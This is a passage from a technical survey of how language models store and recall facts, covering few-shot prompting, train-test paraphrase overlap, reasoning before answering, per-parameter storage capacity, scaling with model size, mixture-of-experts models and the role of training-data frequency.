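This is easier to test with models that have already learned the format. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from templates, and tested them on further questions of the same kind. Examples in the prompt still improved their exact-match scores. Models fine-tuned on facts they had already learned gained about 2 to 4 points. Those fine-tuned on facts that were new to them gained about 9 to 15 points, with one Llama model rising from 28.3% to 41.6%, and format is unlikely to explain gains this large.

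Gong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts builds few useful links between subjects and answers, and that examples temporarily add some. In their theory, the examples concern the same kind of fact as the question, such as other people's birthplaces when the question asks for someone's birthplace. Random examples from Natural Questions seldom match the question this way. Questions about cone cells and Premier League goals, for instance, have little to do with one about the cast of a television series. This effect was therefore probably weaker for GPT-3.

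A model can fail to produce a fact it has stored because of how the prompt is worded. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained a model on facts, such as countries' capitals, written as plain statements. The model could complete those statements almost perfectly. When the prompt asked for the same capitals in the form of a list, it got none right, even after four times as much training. A second model, which had earlier learned to answer several forms of request, retrieved the new facts from a list prompt with high accuracy. Large language models see many forms of question in pretraining, so they should seldom fail this badly, but an unusual prompt could still keep them from producing some of the facts they have stored.

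Examples don't make up for facts that a model lacks altogether. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) added a knowledge-storage component to language models of three sizes and tested them on 13 tasks, including TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The component raised the average score by 1.4 to 1.9 points without examples and by 1.2 to 1.6 points with five. If examples could replace stored knowledge, the gain should have shrunk much more.

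Form therefore seems the better explanation for most of GPT-3's gain on Natural Questions. Gopher's scores fit this explanation, since the first example added 10 points, the next four added 4.4, and the remaining 59 added 3.7. A model can pick up the form from very few examples, whereas a larger and more varied set should be more likely to contain something related to the question.

### Models that follow instructions

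GPT-3 and Gopher were base models, and examples were the easiest way to show them what an answer should look like. For a model further trained to follow instructions, an instruction can replace the examples. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests TriviaQA closed-book with the question followed by "Answer briefly with the answer only." It gives no examples and limits the model's output to 36 tokens.

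The tester sends this text through the model's chat template, which adds markers showing where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. An instruction-tuned model has learned to respond to these markers, and without them it may treat the question as text to continue. Some comparisons still leave the template out. The main experiments in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* did so because some of the 30 models had no template. Every model then gets the same input, but it is less natural for some models than for others.

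Testers can also combine instructions and examples. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) gives base models five solved TriviaQA questions followed by the new question. It gives instruction-tuned models the same kind of prompt, plus a request to answer as briefly as possible.

Examples seem to help instruction-tuned models much less than they help base models. *FewMMBench* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text, giving them zero, four or eight examples. The instruction-tuned models gained little and sometimes did slightly worse, while some base models gained more than ten points. Eight examples were not consistently better than four. In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples gave strong recent models little or no advantage over a zero-shot prompt. Neither study tested closed-book recall, but both fit the idea that examples mostly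 make up for missing instructions.

This creates a problem when a base model and its instruction-tuned version appear in the same comparison. *ListQA* gives the base model examples and tests the tuned version zero-shot, on the grounds that a base model's zero-shot score would not separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to understand the format. This is fairer than testing both models zero-shot, even though the prompts differ. But the examples might also help the base model recall some facts, so the difference between the two scores isn't purely an effect of the extra training.

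### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning also uses solved questions, but unlike few-shot prompting, it changes the model's parameters. A few-shot prompt for Natural Questions contains at most a few dozen solved questions, while a fine-tuned model trains on all 79,168 questions in the NQ-Open training set. The model can learn the form of the answers and which answers are common. It can also learn the answers themselves, which is a problem if the same questions appear in the test set.

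Lewis and colleagues found that many test questions paraphrase a training question. They took 1,000 test questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and had annotators compare each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. In the Natural Questions sample, 32.5% were paraphrases of a training question with the same answer, as were 33.6% in the TriviaQA sample. Of 100 paraphrase pairs they examined, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, one question asks "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", and its paraphrase has "the movie" in place of the band's name. A few were harder to spot, such as two TriviaQA questions that describe the island of Lindisfarne through different saints and clues.

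The overlap exists because the questions were divided at random. A random split can leave paraphrases on both sides, along with any exact duplicates that nobody removed. These repeats arise because many people type nearly the same query into Google and quiz writers like to reuse good facts.

Lewis and colleagues then split the test questions into three groups and scored several systems on each. The table gives exact-match scores on NQ-Open in percent.

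| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | Only the answer in training set | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| FiD, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART, a smaller language model, did no better than a program that looks up the most similar training question and repeats its answer. The program can't give an answer that is missing from the training set, and BART almost never gave one correctly. BART's scores on TriviaQA were similar, at 67.3% on paraphrased questions and 0.8% on questions whose answers it hadn't seen. Lewis and colleagues don't break down T5's TriviaQA results this way, because T5's developers had divided the questions differently.

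T5 clearly recalled some facts from pretraining, but fewer than its total suggests. Its score *x* on all the questions without a paraphrase follows from the other figures:

0.325 × 77.2 + 0.675 × x = 36.6, so x ≈ 17.

This is approximate because the 32.5% comes from a sample. T5 may also have seen a few more paraphrases than the table implies, since it trained on the development questions too.

The overlap is only partly a flaw, because a system that answers real searches will meet the same questions repeatedly, and remembering the answers is useful. The paraphrased questions may also be easier, since people tend to ask about well-known things. FiD, which can search Wikipedia, scored 71% on them and 35% on the questions with neither kind of overlap. But FiD trained on the same questions, so the table doesn't show how much of that gap comes from easier questions and how much from memorization.

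For a comparison with GPT-3, the overlap matters a great deal. By total score, the fine-tuned T5 beats few-shot GPT-3 on Natural Questions by 36.6% to 29.9%. GPT-3's examples could hardly have given away any answers. A test question with a paraphrase has 2.8 of them on average, so the chance that 64 random examples include one is about

64 × 2.8 / 79,168 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%.

GPT-3 has no published split, but the totals still allow a rough comparison. To score as low as T5's 17% on the questions without a paraphrase, GPT-3 would have needed to get about 57% of the paraphrased ones:

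(29.9 − 0.675 × 17) / 0.325 ≈ 57.

A model that had not trained on the paraphrases seems unlikely to show a 40-point gap between the two groups. GPT-3 therefore probably recalled more facts from pretraining than T5 did, even though it scored lower.

The same caution applies to newer training methods. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, with a full reward for an exact match and half for an answer that contained an accepted one. The model's exact-match score rose by 27.1 points, but its lenient score rose by only 9.9, so much of the gain was in the form of its answers. Some of the 9.9 points may also come from paraphrased questions. The 4.2-point rise in its lenient score on Natural Questions is better evidence of improved recall, because the model wasn't trained on that dataset.

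### Reciting or reasoning before the answer

A model can also prepare its own prompt by writing a passage from memory before answering, a method Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. They compare this to a student asked for the tenth decimal of pi, who has probably never read a sentence that states it but can recite the digits from the beginning and count.

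Their method, RECITE, works in three steps:

1. Show the model a few questions, each with a relevant passage, and have it write a passage for the new question.
2. Add the passage to a few-shot prompt and have the model answer.
3. Repeat this 20 times with different passages and choose the most common answer.

On Natural Questions with five examples, RECITE raised the exact-match score of OpenAI's Codex from 31.5% to 35.8% and that of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 25.8% to 28.7%. On TriviaQA, it raised the score of Google's 20-billion-parameter UL2 from 48.7% to 53.4%. These comparisons favor RECITE because the models got only one attempt, with no vote, when given the ordinary prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Sun and colleagues also tested step-by-step reasoning with 20 attempts. PaLM scored 20.5% with one direct answer, 23.7% with reasoning and 26.5% with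 recitation. Recitation itself therefore seems to help, but roughly half of the total gain on HotpotQA could have come from reasoning and voting.

Many current models reason before answering without being shown examples of how to do so. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* measured the effect of this reasoning on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by forcing models to leave it empty. The scores are percentages under the lenient rule.

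| Model | Test | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, with "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

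Reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA by 15 points, twice what GPT-3 gained from 64 examples. Better-formed answers explain little of this gain, because the marking was lenient. The smallest model hardly gained at all, perhaps because it had few facts to recall. Forcing a model to skip its reasoning may also put it in a situation unlike its training, so the difference could overstate the benefit of reasoning.

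Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, avoided this problem by using models trained to work with reasoning on or off. They wanted to know why reasoning helps with questions that need only one fact. In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the model scored 20.6% with reasoning off, 26.2% with this filler and about 28% with its real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the corresponding scores were 45.7%, 55.4% and about 57%.

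Meaningless text can help because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so extra tokens let it calculate more before answering. A single short filler phrase helped less than a long one, which suggests that length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. But beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler worsened results on SimpleQA-Verified.

The content of the reasoning helps too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then gave the model only the related facts from its reasoning, after removing any statement that revealed the answer, and it still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both datasets, recalled facts helped considerably more than filler of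 similar length, as measured by whether any of up to 100 attempts was right.

Recalling false facts can make a model's answers less accurate. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, but only 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors of every kind, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

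*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 13 models fail to recall facts they have stored, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text before it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but couldn't be recalled without it.

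These figures probably exaggerate the gap between storing and recalling. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly. Two of those questions reverse the fact, and a model may know, for instance, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. The preceding text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, many wrong answers in a closed-book test evidently concern facts that the model could produce under better conditions.

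### Choosing a setting

Few-shot testing is the best way to compare what base models have stored, because it removes much of the difference in how they phrase their answers. Five examples are usually enough. Gopher's score on Natural Questions rose 18 points with few-shot examples, and the first five accounted for 14 of them. All the models should get the same examples, and the marking should still allow for different wording.

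For a model meant for chat, a zero-shot prompt in the model's own chat template is closer to real use than a few-shot prompt. The prompt can include a short instruction to answer briefly. Testers should allow reasoning only if people will use the model that way, and they should report the setting with the score, because "zero-shot" covers tests with and without reasoning.

To measure the most a model can recall, a test should let it reason before answering and try each question several times, since several attempts will reveal more than one. The resulting score isn't comparable to the few-shot score of a model that had to answer immediately.

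Fine-tuning makes sense for building a system to answer a known kind of question. It is a useful measure of what a model learned in pretraining only if test questions with no paraphrase in the training set are scored separately.

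## Why do larger models recall more facts?

Larger models can store more facts, roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. Scores on recall tests grow much more slowly, because the extra facts come up in questions less and less often. Each tenfold increase in size therefore tends to add a similar number of points. Training also matters. On TriviaQA, a recent model with 8 billion parameters does far better than one of about the same size from 2021.

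### T5 at four sizes

Roberts and colleagues provided the first clear evidence that larger models recall more facts in 2020, when they fine-tuned T5 models of four sizes to answer questions without documents. The table gives exact-match scores in percent on TriviaQA's development questions and the NQ-Open test questions.

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 23.8 | 25.9 |
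| 770 million | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| 3 billion | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| 11 billion | 42.3 | 32.6 |

The four models were pretrained on the same collection of text, so the larger ones didn't have access to more information. A second set of T5 models, pretrained without labeled tasks, scored nearly the same. The best T5 model, which scored 51.9% on TriviaQA, also had extra pretraining on sentences with a name or date removed.

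The largest model is 50 times the size of the smallest, which is 1.7 tenfold increases, since log₁₀ 50 ≈ 1.7. The gain for each tenfold increase is therefore

TriviaQA: (42.3 − 23.8) / 1.7 ≈ 10.9 points

Natural Questions: (32.6 − 25.9) / 1.7 ≈ 3.9 points

The smaller gain on Natural Questions is partly due to the fine-tuning. Copying the answer to the most similar training question scores 26.7%, slightly more than the smallest T5, so that model may have reached its score while recalling very little from pretraining. Strict marking also reduces the measured gain, because it gives no credit for many of the extra facts a larger model gets right.

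Larger models may recall more facts because they have more parameters to store them in. But they also do more computation for every token, so they might just be better at finding facts that smaller models have stored too. These results don't separate the two explanations, so researchers have measured storage directly and built models that gain parameters without doing more computation.

### How much can one parameter hold?

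Information theory measures storage in bits. Recording which of *n* equally likely possibilities is true takes log₂ *n* bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. Nobody knows how many bits of fact a real training text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of invented people. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

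Allen-Zhu and Li drew each detail at random from a fixed list, so they could calculate its information content. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, which makes a birth date worth 16 bits. Everything about one person, apart from the name, comes to 47.6 bits. They trained models from scratch on these biographies and checked how much probability each model gave to the right details:

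bits learned = log₂(number of possible values) + log₂ P(right value)

A model that is certain of the right birth date has learned all 16 bits. If it gives the right date a probability of 0.25, it has learned 16 − 2 = 14 bits, and if it guesses at random, it has learned none. The model's capacity is the total number of bits it has learned about all the people, including their names, divided by its number of parameters.

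When the models saw every fact 1,000 times, their peak capacity was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, whether they had many narrow layers or a few wide ones. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half, and only models right at the limit of their capacity lost noticeable accuracy.

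Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The number of bits memorized is the information in the strings minus the bits still needed to encode them using the trained model's probabilities.

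Morris and colleagues trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount it memorized stopped rising. In their standard setting, models held an average of 3.5 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters can hold 3.5 million bits, or about 5,000 of these strings. They treat this as a lower bound, since training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

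The two figures measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the procedure of Morris and colleagues but used random labels instead of random strings, and found a capacity lower than both figures, at about 0.8 bits per parameter. A range of somewhere between one and four bits per parameter is safer to use than any single number.

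A parameter's capacity also depends little on how precisely the computer stores it. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The studies agree more closely on how capacity grows. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model could hold grew linearly with its size. A line fitted to models of up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) also reports linear growth, but capacity wasn't proportional to size. A model with 55 million parameters held one million facts, while one about three times as large, with 160 million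 parameters, held seven million. Perhaps a small model needs much of its capacity for other things before it can store any facts.

### Why a million parameters aren't enough for TriviaQA

By these estimates, TriviaQA should be easy to memorize. It has 40,478 different answers, and picking one of them takes log₂ 40,478 ≈ 15.3 bits. For all the question-answer pairs, that makes

95,956 × 15.3 ≈ 1.5 million bits,

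which would fit into about 730,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The smallest T5 model has 300 times as many parameters, yet it got fewer than a quarter of the questions right.

The calculation leaves out the spelling of each answer, but even at 50 bits per answer, storing this would add only about 2 million bits. It also leaves out the ability to understand the questions, which takes far more parameters, but a model needs that ability for any text it reads.

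Larger models recall more facts mainly because nothing in pretraining indicates which facts a test will cover, so all the facts in the training text have to share the same parameters. The text mentions the inspiration for *The Guns of Navarone* along with football results, product codes and shop opening hours. Suppose it contains a billion facts and each takes 15 bits, like a TriviaQA answer. Storing them all would take 15 billion bits, or 7.5 billion parameters at 2 bits each. At the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts seen 100 times, it would take 15 billion parameters.

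Useless text in the training data reduces how much factual knowledge a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with others about so many people that each came up too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. When these extra biographies made up seven eighths of the training text, a model that saw the useful facts 100 times stored only about a twentieth of what it stored without the extra biographies. After 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, it had recovered most of the loss.

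Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The estimate depends on a guess about how much knowledge those texts contain. If it is even roughly right, models of this size have room for nearly everything in TriviaQA, and they miss questions because they haven't learned the answers, not because they lack space.

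### Why scores rise with the logarithm of size

If storage grows in proportion to size, a model with ten times the parameters should hold about ten times as many facts, but scores rise much less. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a test of world knowledge on which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.6% and the 7-billion version scored 48.9%. They warn against concluding that the larger model stores only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

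The gap makes sense if people mention a few facts very often and most facts hardly ever. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

1. Rank all facts by how often people mention them. Under a common power law, Zipf's law, the second fact gets half as many mentions as the first, the third gets a third as many, and the fact at rank *r* gets 1/*r* as many.
2. Suppose that a model stores the *K* most frequently mentioned facts out of a total of *M*.
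3. Suppose also that questions ask about facts as often as people mention them. The share of questions that the model can answer is then the share of all mentions that its *K* facts account for:

accuracy = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*)

4. A sum of this kind grows like the logarithm of its last number, so accuracy is approximately log *K* / log *M*.
5. Storage is proportional to size, so *K* = *cN* for a model with *N* parameters, where *c* is the number of facts stored per parameter. This gives

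accuracy ≈ (log₁₀ *N* + log₁₀ *c*) / log₁₀ *M*.

Multiplying *N* by ten adds 1 to log₁₀ *N*, so it always adds 1 / log₁₀ *M* to the accuracy. With a billion facts in total, the gain is one ninth, or about 11 percentage points.

| Facts stored | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% |
| 10 million | 78% |
| 100 million | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% |

The first step in the table requires 9 million extra facts and the last requires 900 million, but each adds about the same number of points.

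The 11 points are close to T5's gain on TriviaQA only by coincidence, since assuming a total of a million facts would have given 17 points. Matching T5's 3.9-point gain on Natural Questions would require assuming more than 10²⁵ facts, which is absurd. The argument explains the general shape of the curve, but the slope also depends on fine-tuning and how answers are marked.

The result also depends on how quickly mentions fall off. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before if they fall off faster than 1/*r*, and more if they fall off more slowly. T5's gains on TriviaQA did grow slightly, from 4.9 to 6.4 to 7.2 points, over three increases of about the same factor.

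How scores grow with model size depends mostly on which facts the questions cover. If facts are ranked from best known to most obscure, scores rise with the logarithm of size when there are as many questions about facts ranked from 1 million to 10 million as about those ranked from 10 million to 100 million. Quiz writers avoid the most obscure facts, so quiz scores should level off once a model knows nearly everything the writers would think of asking.

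### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate these sizes by asking each model about increasingly obscure facts. To do this, Li had to measure how closely recall follows size in models whose sizes are public, over a far wider range than T5 covers.

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of rarity. Many ask when a university, museum or bridge opened. Others ask for a named computer scientist's research field and one example of their work, which makes it hard to get full marks by guessing. Models answer from memory, and a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

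Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters can answer it but Qwen 2.5 with 7.6 billion cannot. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models could answer.

After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models, whose sizes ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

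score = 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points. The fit has an R² of 0.91, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

Even so, the score gives only a rough estimate of any one model's size. The estimate is within a factor of 3.2 of the true size in 90% of cases, so a model that appears to have 100 billion parameters could have from about 31 billion to 320 billion. On Li's line, a factor of 3.2 corresponds to 15.9 × log₁₀ 3.2 ≈ 8 points. Models of the same size can evidently differ by several points because of their training or their willingness to answer.

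The trend looks quite different within each tier.

| Tier | First model in the series to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | 2.2 |

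In the first of the seven tiers, most models already answer correctly, so extra size adds little. In the last, hardly any open model is large enough to answer many questions correctly. Scores differ most between models in the middle tiers. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply at a different model size, and the average of the seven curves is close to a straight line.

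The straight line is therefore partly a product of the test's design. Li chose sorting models that were spread out in size and gave every tier equal weight, which comes close to the even spread of rarity that the logarithmic argument needs. The results are good evidence that larger models from many developers know rarer facts, but not that an ordinary collection of questions would also produce a straight line. The share of mentions grows logarithmically, while the number of stored facts grows in proportion to size, so Li is also slightly off in explaining the line by logarithmic growth in the number of facts above a frequency cutoff.

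Two researchers reran the analysis from the paper's first version and described its faults in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. That version deducted points for wrong answers, but its code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models that guessed a lot. In addition, about 9% of the questions, mostly in the hard tiers, were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

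The critics offered 1.5 trillion as proof that the estimates depend heavily on the scoring, not as the true size. Li agreed, and replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Li calculated that reasonable variations in the method put GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion. The revised version, the source of the figures above, drops the penalty and gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A range that wide is of little use for a single closed model, but the relationship between size and recall among open models held up under the criticism.

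### Storage or calculation?

Mixture-of-experts models help show whether larger models recall more facts because they can store more or because they do more calculation. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. How much it can store therefore depends on its total number of parameters, while how much it calculates depends on the number it uses for a given token, called active parameters.

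Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. The critics pointed out that this exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. When they compared prediction errors instead, using the first version's figures, the error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

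Controlled experiments are more convincing. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained models on phone books of invented five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, then measured the largest book each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on the model's total parameters, regardless of how many were active. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

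Jelassi and colleagues then trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text and averaged their scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three similar tests. Models with the same total number of parameters scored about the same, even when one used far fewer of them at a time. The training text included the tests' training questions, so some of the right answers probably came from paraphrases of test questions. The scores are therefore a poor measure of general knowledge, but a model has to store those answers too, so the comparison still shows that recall depends mainly on how much a model can store.

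Allen-Zhu and Li reached a similar conclusion with their biographies. A model with 32 experts in each layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet a dense model's capacity per parameter was just 1.3 times higher.

More computation can still help a model find a fact it has stored. On Li's questions, reasoning before answering improved 18 of 30 models and added 2.3 points on average. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh, presumably because the models had stored few of those answers.

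### Recall and reasoning at the same size

Adding experts helps reasoning much less than it helps recall. In the experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, mixture-of-experts models did worse on mathematics and common sense than dense models with the same total number of parameters. For finding the shortest route through a network, the number of active parameters predicted performance better than the total number.

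Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can reduce accuracy on some tasks. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens of text. As they added experts, accuracy on TriviaQA kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell. This happened although the larger models were better at predicting their training text. Neither further training on such problems nor choosing the most common answer from 128 attempts removed the decline.

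Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that in larger models, each expert is trained on too little text to learn to reason, but the extra experts can still store facts. With more text, the peak might come at a larger size.

Recall and reasoning have also developed differently over time. According to a proposed "densing law", models need half as many parameters to reach a given level of ability every three and a half months or so. If this applied to facts, scores on Li's questions should rise by about 1.3 points a month among models of the same size. Li tested the prediction on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

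score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

The estimate for *c* was 0.13 points a month, far below the prediction, and its 95% interval (−0.04 to 0.33) includes zero. Li repeated the calculation for other tests, using developers' published scores, and for the 93 models in the main analysis.

| Test | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
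| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions on rare facts | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

At the same size, newer models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and hardly any on the two tests of recall. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond probably comes from models reasoning for longer before they answer, and ten models are too few to conclude much about SimpleQA. But the contrast is large, and the lack of progress on rare facts remained when the critics tried other scoring rules and allowed for differences between developers.

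Li attributes the contrast to the nature of facts. A method for solving equations works on any number of problems, so a better method can replace many memorized examples. But the founding year of an obscure museum can't be worked out from other facts. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits, and no better method can reduce that.

This argument gives an upper limit on what a model can store, but it doesn't explain why newer models don't get closer to it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, training on text that was seven-eighths useless cut the amount a model stored by a factor of 20, so better training text could in principle let a model of the same size recall much more. Perhaps developers see little value in teaching small models obscure facts, such as the years in which museums were founded.

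Li's data may also miss a real improvement. The top of Li's interval, 0.33 points a month, comes to 4 points a year, as much as a model would gain from being 1.8 times larger. Some newer models also decline to answer when they are unsure, and Li's scoring treats this as not knowing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Overall, Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. Both are closed models and not part of the trend, but Li suspects that refusals also explain why Llama 4 Scout, an open model with 109 billion parameters, scored like one with 18 billion.

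### Do results on rare facts apply to TriviaQA?

TriviaQA's questions are about better-known things than most of Li's. Total parameters clearly matter for TriviaQA too, since Jelassi and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues both included it in their experiments.

T5 gained about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, but its scores were still below 50%. Once models answer most questions correctly, TriviaQA should behave like Li's easiest tiers, where extra size adds little. TriviaQA is therefore better at distinguishing small models from medium ones than at distinguishing very large models from each other.

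Models of similar size do seem to have improved on TriviaQA. The 7.1-billion-parameter version of Gopher scored 36.1% in 2021, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has only slightly more parameters, scored 65.0% before Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it. GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters as this Llama model, scored only 6.2 points higher, at 71.2%. The prompts and question sets may differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 29-point gap between Gopher and Llama.

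The likely explanation is that the Llama model trained on far more text than the Gopher models. Morris and colleagues cite a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. A fact that appears 100 times in a small collection may appear thousands of times in a large one, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that going from 100 to 1,000 exposures doubles how much a model can store. The smaller Gopher model could probably have stored many more of TriviaQA's facts, but they didn't appear often enough in its training text for it to learn them.

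Li's data couldn't have shown most of this improvement, because the earliest model in the sample dates from September 2023, when developers were already training small models on very large collections of text. The rarest facts may also appear too few times, even in 15 trillion tokens, for a small model to learn them.

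## How does training data decide which facts a model recalls?

The more often a fact appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to recall it. To recall rare facts, a model needs to be much larger or to be trained on text that presents them in many different ways. The choice of text matters too, and a small model trained on better-chosen text can beat a larger one on quiz questions. The training data may also contain the test questions, but this seems to have made little difference to GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

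### Counting the documents behind an answer

It is hard to count how often a training text states a fact, because the same fact can take countless forms. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count takes four steps:

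1. Run an entity linker over the training text. This program finds names and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Record which documents mention which entries.
2. Run the same program over the question and its accepted answers, and take the most common entry among the answers.
3. Of the entries in the question, take the one that appears most often in the same documents as the answer.
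4. Count the documents that mention both.

The first step took about three weeks for 2.1 terabytes of text on a machine with 128 processor cores.

The count includes documents that mention both names without answering the question. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information but not enough, and the other 40% did not help.

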